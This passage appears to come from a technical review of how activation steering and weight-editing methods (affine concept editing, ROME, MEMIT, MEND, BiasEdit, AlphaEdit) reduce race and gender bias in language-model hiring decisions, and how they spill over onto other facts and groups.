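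$$\tilde{d} = \frac{r_+ - r_-}{\sigma + \epsilon}, \qquad u = \frac{\tilde{d}}{\lVert \tilde{d} \rVert}$$

The constant $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero. The midpoint between the groups along this direction is

$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_+ \cdot u + r_- \cdot u)$$

While the model runs, affine concept editing moves its activity $v$ to the midpoint for both attributes, at every token and in every layer:

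$$v' = v - \sum_{d \in \{\text{race},\, \text{gender}\}} (v \cdot u_d - b_d)\, u_d$$

As an invented example with one attribute, two dimensions and equal standard deviations, suppose the averages are $r_+ = (5, 5)$ for texts about white people and $r_- = (1, 2)$ for texts about Black people. The difference is $(4, 3)$, so $u = (0.8, 0.6)$. Along this direction, the averages lie at 7 and 2, and the midpoint is 4.5.

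A résumé with a white name produces the activity $(6, 7)$, which has a component of 9 along $u$. The edit subtracts $4.5u$, leaving $(2.4, 4.3)$. The same résumé with a Black name produces $(2, 4)$, which has a component of 4 along $u$. The edit adds $0.5u$, which also gives $(2.4, 4.3)$, so the rest of the model can no longer distinguish the two versions.

Ordinary ablation would set the position along $u$ to zero instead of 4.5. Both versions would then end up at $(-1.2, 1.6)$, which removes the difference due to race just as fully. But zero does not lie between the two averages, so the result may be less like the model's normal activity. This may be why ablation sometimes did more damage. In early tests, ablation worked for Gemma-2 27B and Mistral, but the Gemma-3 models stopped giving valid answers.

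The edit can also remove information about other concepts. Suppose more experience adds $(0, 1)$ to a résumé's activity. Part of that change lies along the race direction $u$, so the edit shrinks the change from length 1 to 0.8. The edit leaves only concepts at right angles to $u$ unaffected.

The example also depends on the new name shifting the activity exactly along $u$. If the résumé with the Black name had produced $(2, 5)$, the edit would have moved it to $(1.92, 4.94)$, and the model could still have distinguished the two versions. Even the groups' averages can stay different after the edit. If the first coordinate varied twice as much as the second, dividing by the standard deviations would tilt $u$, and the edit would leave about a third of the distance between the averages.

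An earlier method, LEACE, makes the groups' averages identical, which guarantees that no linear classifier can recover the attribute. But LEACE requires densely labelled data, and Karvonen and Marks point out that labels for every token are often unavailable for modern language models. Their own method lacks this guarantee, so the evidence that it works has to come from the models' decisions.

### Results of the edit

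They tested the edit on four open models. It reduced the gaps in interview rates to under 1 percentage point in most tests and under 2.5 in all of them. The prompts still contained the instructions against discrimination, so they compared the instructions alone with the instructions plus the edit.

The table shows how the edit affected general knowledge, measured by MMLU, and the share of applicants each model would interview in the realistic setting.

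| Model | MMLU | Applicants interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

Two models lost almost no knowledge, but Gemma-3 12B lost a noticeable amount. With the generic prompts, where there was little bias to correct, interview rates changed by at most 1.8 points. Karvonen and Marks say that the larger changes in the realistic setting come mainly from correcting bias.

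That is plausible for Mistral. Its average interview rate was 39.7% with a gap of 11 points, which implies rates of roughly 45% for Black applicants and 34% for white ones. After the edit, both rates were about 33%, so nearly all of the change came from Black applicants getting fewer interviews. Neither group got more interviews, though someone who thinks identical résumés should get identical decisions will regard the change as a correction.

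This explanation doesn't account for the 13.5-point rise in Gemma-3 12B's interview rate. Even if the race and gender gaps were both 11 points and the edit had raised everyone to the rate of the most favoured group, the average would have risen by only 11 points. The edit must therefore have changed something else about how the model judges applicants. Karvonen and Marks don't report a control with random directions, which would help to show what else changed.

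An earlier study by Nguyen and Tan (2025), *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, included such a control. It tested two small models on invented applications for university places and jobs. In Gemma 2B, a trained search found 500 directions, out of 2,048, that together carry the race suggested by an applicant's name. Replacing the activity along these directions with its average over all races cut the bias score by 58% for admissions and 38% for hiring. Removing 500 random directions instead made the model reject every applicant, which gave it a bias score of zero, the best possible.

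Their method didn't transfer well. The directions from the admissions task also reduced bias in hiring, but when the same admissions details appeared as a bulleted list, acceptance rates for the four racial groups fell from 37–44% to 1–5%. Partly because of this result, Karvonen and Marks took their directions from invented scenarios and tested them on real résumés, and their edit did transfer. It changes only one direction for each attribute, which may help explain why it did less damage.

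### Instructions as an alternative

Instructions were less reliable than edits in both studies. In Nguyen and Tan's hiring task, an instruction not to discriminate raised Gemma 2B's bias score from 8.6 to 20.3, and several other wordings made the model reject everyone. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that five models favoured women in a test with Japanese résumés, even after an instruction to disregard names and gender.

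In the general steering experiments, by contrast, written prompts did at least as well. One difference is that an employer can't easily use a prompt to stop a model from representing a name in its input, but an edit can change that representation.

Simple edits don't always work. *DSO* (2025) reports a hiring test for Qwen models that process both images and text. In the smaller model, an instruction lowered a measure of gender bias from 35.2% to 34.6%, and adding a fixed direction lowered it to 33.9%. An edit optimised to reduce the bias lowered it to 17.6%, but accuracy on unambiguous cases fell from 94.8% to 91.8%.

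### Equal interview rates and unequal errors

Karvonen and Marks compared interview rates but had no record of who would have done the job well. Error rates can differ between groups even when interview rates are equal. Suppose a model assesses 100 résumés, each first with a man's name and then with a woman's.

| | Man's name | Woman's name |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, interviewed | 35 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
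| Unqualified, interviewed | 5 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| All interviewed | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 |

The demographic parity gap is zero, but the equal opportunity gap is 30 percentage points. The name could have changed the decision for as few as 30 résumés, 15 in each direction. Karvonen and Marks test for significance with McNemar's test, which compares the number of changes in each direction, so it would find no bias here.

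If every résumé got the same decision under both names, the errors would be equal too. An evaluator should therefore count how many decisions depend on the name. Nguyen and Tan's bias score measures this by taking the standard deviation of the decisions on each application under names from four racial groups, then averaging over all applications and multiplying by 100. Because the standard deviation is calculated for each application before averaging, changes in opposite directions don't cancel out.

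In their hiring results, averaging out race cut the gap between the most and least favoured groups by 80%, from 7.5 percentage points to 1.5, but the bias score fell only from 8.55 to 5.31. The score is an average across applications. An application counts as 43 if one group's decision differs from the other three, 50 if the groups split evenly, and 0 if all four get the same decision. Race therefore still affected the decision on about 11% to 12% of applications, compared with 17% to 20% before.

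*Bias in the Tails* (2026) describes a similar effect without editing. Language models scored either full résumés or a single evaluative sentence from a model-written summary. They showed consistent racial preferences when scoring the full résumés. These preferences disappeared when the models scored only the sentence, but scores for the same résumé under different names varied about twice as much, and differences of two or more points (out of 10) became three times as common. An applicant could still lose an interview because of their name, although no group lost interviews more often than another.

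### Correlated information

A résumé contains many clues to a person's background besides the name. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), 18 models assessed anonymised résumés written for the Singapore job market. The models could infer ethnicity from the languages applicants spoke and gender from their hobbies. Résumés that suggested Chinese or white men did better than those that suggested Malay or Indian women.

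Karvonen and Marks tested one such clue. They removed names and added membership in the alumni network of either a historically Black college such as Howard or a mostly white one such as Georgetown. The models favoured applicants from the Black colleges, and the edit greatly reduced this preference even though its directions came from other texts. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college also suggests prestige and region, but argue that an edit aimed at race would hardly have worked if race weren't involved. This is a good argument, although it covers only one kind of clue.

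Race and gender might also affect a model's impression of someone's ability, and editing the model along its race and gender directions could leave part of this effect in place. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, measured this impression in three open models. They subtracted the average activity on sentences by novices from the average on sentences by experts, and used the result as a direction for expertise. Steering along this direction changed hiring decisions. In Gemma-2-9B, steering towards "novice" lowered the hiring rate from 78.4% to 52.7%.

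Fuentes and Mueller report that on a modified version of Karvonen and Marks's task, hiring rates didn't differ significantly between demographic groups, but internal scores did. They conclude that testing behaviour alone can miss a bias that might appear in other circumstances. However, the scores are only loosely related to the decisions. In Llama-3-8B, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones.

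### When gender or race is relevant

The edit acts on every token, so it also affects texts in which a person's sex or race matters. A model that summarises medical records has to take into account whether a patient could be pregnant, and one that checks a company's hiring for discrimination has to identify who belongs to which group. Karvonen and Marks say they want to neutralise the influence of race and gender on decisions without necessarily erasing the concepts, and that an edited model might still retain knowledge of the stereotype about nurses. MMLU isn't designed to test whether such knowledge survives. It would be worth testing directly, because factual gender knowledge was lost in the neuron experiments. Since the edit leaves the model's weights unchanged, an employer can limit the harm by switching it on only for screening résumés.

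Removing gender and race from a model has limits even in hiring. These experiments use the same résumés for both groups, but real groups of applicants may differ in schooling, work history or gaps in employment, sometimes because of earlier discrimination. A blind model's decisions will reflect those differences, and it can't use group membership to correct for them, as the better rules in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's model did.

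### Evidence from newer models

Later studies have confirmed that models can be biased in hiring, but the bias does not always favour the same groups. The Japanese study found the same preference for women. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that inclusive language in the job advertisement gave non-white applicants an advantage, while language about cultural fit put them at a disadvantage. In principle the midpoint edit should handle both cases, because it removes the difference between groups whichever one the model favours. But Karvonen and Marks tested it only where the bias favoured Black applicants and women.

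The evidence for the edit comes from four open models released in 2024 and early 2025. Commercial models showed the bias too, but outside researchers and employers can't edit those because the companies don't give customers access to a model's internal activity. An employer using a commercial model has to rely on the developer to make the edit, or choose an open model instead.

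## Editing single facts in a language model

The midpoint edit changes a model's activity while it runs, but not its weights. Engineers can also rewrite the weights, and since 2022 some have used interpretability research to correct one fact at a time, such as what the model says about a person's citizenship or gender. These edits can also change the model's answers about other people, or about other facts of the same person's life.

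### From tracing a fact to rewriting it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where a model stores a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. Run the model normally and record its activity at every token and layer.
2. Add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", so that the model usually no longer answers "Seattle".
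3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the original activity at one token and layer.

The importance of that activity is the amount by which restoring it raises the probability of the right answer:

$$\text{effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{noisy}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Restoring layer 15's activity at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, feed-forward layers had an effect of up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about a subject once the model has processed the whole name.

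Their editing method, ROME, uses one of these layers as a lookup table. The layer's neurons produce a list of activities $k$, the key, which mostly depends on the subject. A weight matrix $W$ turns the key into an output $v = Wk$, which carries what the layer has stored about that subject. To change a fact, ROME first searches for an output $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer. It then changes $W$ so that the subject's key $k_*$ produces $v_*$:

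$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. Among all the changes that insert the new fact, this one disturbs the outputs for that sample least. But every other subject uses the same matrix, and multiplying the formula by another subject's key $k$ gives the change in that subject's output:

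$$\hat{W}k - Wk = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

The fraction is the share of the edit that reaches the other subject. In an invented example, a layer has three neurons and $C$ is the identity matrix. If an engineer edits a fact about a physicist whose key is $(2, 1, 0)$, a second physicist with the key $(1, 1, 0)$ gets 60% of the change, and a singer with the key $(0, 0, 3)$ gets none. In a real model, $C$ reduces the overlap for keys that are common on Wikipedia. People whom Wikipedia rarely mentions contribute little to the sample, so the formula protects them less.

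Meng and colleagues tested this spillover by editing false facts into models and then asking about related subjects. Before the edits, GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, gave the true answer a higher probability than the false one for 83.0% of these subjects. The share was 78.9% after edits with ROME and 53.9% after edits with MEND, an earlier method that trains a small network to predict weight changes. After MEND changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine in GPT-2 XL, that model also described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in medicine.

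### Whether finding a fact helps to edit it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that causal tracing barely helps predict whether an edit will succeed once the layer is known, although ROME's success had seemed to confirm that tracing found the right place to edit. The paper tested 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Tracing placed many of them outside the layers that engineers usually edit, but edits in the usual layers still worked. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

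The team also tried erasing and strengthening facts, edits for which the location might matter more. Across the variants, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. It was no better at predicting whether an edit would leave neighbouring subjects unchanged.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model adds in other layers. Causal tracing may therefore correctly show where a fact passes through the model without showing the best place to change it. They accept that tracing usefully pointed to the last token of the subject's name. They tested only short English facts, in models of up to six billion parameters. Still, an engineer can't assume that editing a fact where tracing found it will make the edit precise.

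### Confidence about other people

Most tests of editing count all accidental changes equally, whoever they affect. In *Flex Tape Can't Fix That*, Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues (2024) built a dataset called SEESAW-CF to break these changes down by group. It contains 3,516 edits to people's field of work, citizenship, gender, birthplace or native language. They tested three editing methods on GPT-J: constrained fine-tuning (ordinary training with a limit on how far each weight can move), MEND, and MEMIT, a successor to ROME that edits many facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers. They tested only MEMIT on Llama 2, Mistral and the chat versions of both, and all five models are now old.

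One test measures how an edit affects the model's answers about other people for whom the new value was already correct. For instance, after someone's native language is changed from Dutch to English, the model is prompted for Barack Obama's native language. The score is the change in how strongly the model favours the correct answer, "English", over "Dutch". A negative score means the model has become less confident in the correct answer. The table shows GPT-J's scores after citizenship edits, by the geographic origin of the people in the questions.

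| Origin | Fine-tuning | MEND | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| Western Europe | −0.02 | −0.03 | 0.01 |
| Eastern Europe | −0.02 | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| Middle East | −0.02 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| East Asia | −0.09 | −0.28 | 0.09 |
| Africa | 0.01 | −0.20 | 0.11 |

Halevy and colleagues report that edited models became less confident about Asian and African people. The MEND column strongly supports this, but the MEMIT column shows the opposite. A second table in their paper gives several of the MEMIT figures with the opposite sign, but their results by race agree with the signs shown here. Birthplace edits with MEND also reversed the pattern, with scores of −0.15 for North Americans, −0.14 for Western Europeans, −0.09 for Africans and −0.06 for East Asians.

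In the other four models, most changes were smaller than 0.01. After citizenship edits, all four became slightly less confident about Black people and slightly more confident about East Asian people. The paper's summary figures don't show how small these changes are. For example, Mistral's chat version lost confidence in 33% of the combinations of race and property, but this figure counts every fall, however small.

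The MEND result may also depend on a few countries. Confidence fell for Black and East Asian citizens of African and Asian countries, but much less for citizens of North American countries, regardless of race. The dataset's citizenship values include only two African and six Asian countries, but 77 European ones.

The test also can't detect whether an edit makes the model mislabel men as women, because it covers only women. After MEND edits to gender, scores rose by about 0.9 for every racial group tested, but an edit from male to female could raise the score by making the model more likely to call anyone female.

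### Field of work after an edit to gender or birthplace

A second test measures whether editing one fact about a person affects the model's answers about another fact about the same person. In one case, the team edited the model to change the physicist Lee Alvin DuBridge's gender from male to female, then had it complete "Lee Alvin DuBridge's field of work is". The edit shouldn't affect his field, so the model should give the right answer as often as before. The table shows how often GPT-J ranked the right field first.

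| Edited property | Before | Fine-tuning | MEND | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 24% | 17% | 2% | 7% |
| Birthplace | 22% | 19% | 15% | 12% |
| Citizenship | 18% | 20% | 8% | 13% |

GPT-J answered few of these questions correctly even before editing, and accuracy could fall further in models that started higher. MEMIT edits to gender lowered accuracy on field of work by 32 percentage points in Llama 2 and 31 in Mistral. Edits to birthplace lowered it by 38 and 29 points, respectively, and edits to citizenship by 31 and 34. Accuracy hardly changed in the chat version of Llama 2.

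Halevy and colleagues interpret this as evidence of gender and nationality bias, because the models seem to connect these properties with people's work. A simpler explanation is the design of the editors. In ROME and MEMIT, the key identifies the person rather than the property, so an edit to DuBridge's gender replaces an output that may also encode DuBridge's profession. An edit to a property unrelated to demographics might do just as much damage, but the team didn't test one. Edits to field of work also lowered accuracy on citizenship, by 15 points in Llama 2.

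The edits also affected longer texts. Three annotators compared 252 pairs of descriptions that GPT-J wrote before and after MEMIT edits, scoring each flaw from −1 (more present before) to 1 (more present after). The average score was 0.51 for sexism after gender edits and 0.17 for xenophobia after citizenship edits. The annotators knew which text came from the edited model, which could have influenced their scores. Their definition of sexism also included linking women with certain professions, which is more likely to come up once the text is about a woman. Neither point explains why one description introduced the physicist Arthur Leonard Schawlow as "a female cat".

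These harms come from false or demeaning statements about people, not from unequal decisions such as loan approvals. They can affect one person, or people who had nothing to do with the edit. An edit that damaged the model's knowledge of every group equally would create no disparity, but the model would still spread false information. Transgender people have a particular reason for concern, because an edit that corrects a transgender woman's gender may cause the model to get her profession wrong.

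### Using edits against stereotypes

The same methods can target stereotypes. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Potential and Challenges of Model Editing for Social Debiasing*, tested seven editing methods on pairs of sentences from StereoSet. They used only pairs for which the model gave a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence, and edited the model to make the other sentence more likely.

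Single edits with MEMIT reversed Llama 2's preference in 94% of cases, and the model kept 99% of its answers to unrelated questions. But the edits were tied to particular wordings. All the paraphrases of the preferred sentence were more likely than the stereotyped sentence and all its paraphrases in only 3% of cases. This test is strict, but removing a stereotype requires changing more than one sentence.

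Removing many stereotypes takes many edits, and these did serious damage. The next table shows Llama 2's results after a long series of edits. CrowS-Pairs gives the percentage of sentence pairs in which the model prefers the stereotype, so 50 is ideal. WinoGrande tests common-sense reasoning with two-choice questions, and OpenBookQA tests science knowledge with four-choice questions.

| Editor | CrowS-Pairs | WinoGrande | OpenBookQA |
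|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9 | 69.1% | 31.4% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 64.8 | 68.6% | 31.3% |
| MEND | 52.7 | 50.7% | 15.2% |
| ROME | 47.5 | 50.1% | 14.5% |
| MEMIT | 42.1 | 50.8% | 14.9% |

Yan and colleagues rate MEMIT best at reducing bias because it has the lowest CrowS-Pairs score, but a neutral score is 50, so MEMIT's 42.1 overshoots it. More importantly, MEND and ROME scored close to 50 on both CrowS-Pairs and WinoGrande, which is about what a model would score by choosing at random. The only editor in the table that preserved the model's abilities barely reduced its bias.

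General damage could also explain why edits aimed at one kind of stereotype reduced others, which the team counts as useful generalisation. The model was biased on every pair before editing, so any disturbance could only improve the result. MEMIT edits about race reversed the model's preference for 35% of the pairs about race and 36% of the pairs about professions, so they had no special effect on race.

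### BiasEdit

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BIASEDIT*, designed BiasEdit, the weight editor that Chand and colleagues later compared with steering. Its small networks, which resemble MEND's, train on StereoSet items and learn to minimise

$$KL(P'_s \,\|\, P'_a) + KL(P'_a \,\|\, P'_s) + \lambda\, KL(P_m \,\|\, P'_m)$$

where $P$ and $P'$ are the model's probabilities before and after the edit, and $s$, $a$ and $m$ stand for the stereotyped, opposite and meaningless versions of a sentence. The first two terms make the model treat the stereotype and its opposite alike. The third, the retention term, penalises changes to the probability of the meaningless version.

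The stereotype score fell close to the ideal of 50 in all four models. The table shows the results for gender and the language modelling score.

| Model | Stereotype score | Language modelling score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 65.6 → 49.4 | 93.4 → 84.6 |
| Gemma 2B | 69.3 → 48.6 | 94.6 → 89.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.2 → 46.2 | 93.6 → 84.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.3 → 49.2 | 95.8 → 82.4 |

After editing, Llama 3 prefers the meaningless version in about 18% of comparisons, up from 4%, though Xu and colleagues describe the effect on language modelling as small. Its combined iCAT score still rises from 53 to 81. Without the retention term, GPT-2 medium reached a stereotype score of 52.6, which looks nearly unbiased, but it preferred the meaningless version in more than half of comparisons.

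Other abilities suffered less. Llama 3's accuracy on BoolQ, a reading test, fell from 70.0% to 65.2%, and most other changes were under two points. The improvement didn't always carry over to new wordings. When the team replaced the words that complete each sentence with synonyms, editing moved Mistral's stereotype score further from 50, raising it from 48.2 to 58.2 for gender and from 53.5 to 58.2 for religion.

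Xu and colleagues also adapted causal tracing to stereotypes. It pointed to feed-forward layers near both the bottom and the top of the network, but editing the bottom layers did much more damage to language modelling. They therefore had to try editing different layers, and they reported the best results, which may make BiasEdit look somewhat better than it is. Chand and colleagues edited only the second-to-last layer of each model. Their pooled figures don't show how much of the harm to other groups came from BiasEdit.

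### Newer editors

Editing methods have improved since the study of SEESAW-CF. AlphaEdit, which *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) describes, restricts each weight change $\Delta W$ so that it has almost no effect on a sample of keys $K_0$ that stand for knowledge worth preserving:

$$\Delta W K_0 \approx 0$$

This should reduce spillover onto people whom the sample represents well, but it may not do so for others. The choice of sample can matter a lot. In *Moir* (2026), AlphaEdit with Wikipedia statistics reduced the maths and coding scores of Qwen3, a newer model, to nearly zero, while a different set of statistics kept them close to normal. Two other models were stable with either set.

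Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, argue that the problem has a more basic cause than the choice of sample. A model's activity varies a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, so even a small edit can overwhelm the normal signal in a direction with little variation. If activity usually varies by 0.001 along a direction, a change of 0.01 is ten times the normal signal. In their experiments, methods that edit weights consistently damaged the models' core abilities. Looking up the new fact in an external text and adding it to the prompt worked better in every condition they tested, and it doesn't change the model's stored knowledge about other people.

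Tests of the newer editors have mostly measured general ability. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026), for example, tracks general ability over as many as 10,000 edits. There seems to be no published test of how these editors affect different demographic groups. Researchers could use SEESAW-CF for such a test, but they would need to add questions about people who don't share the new value.
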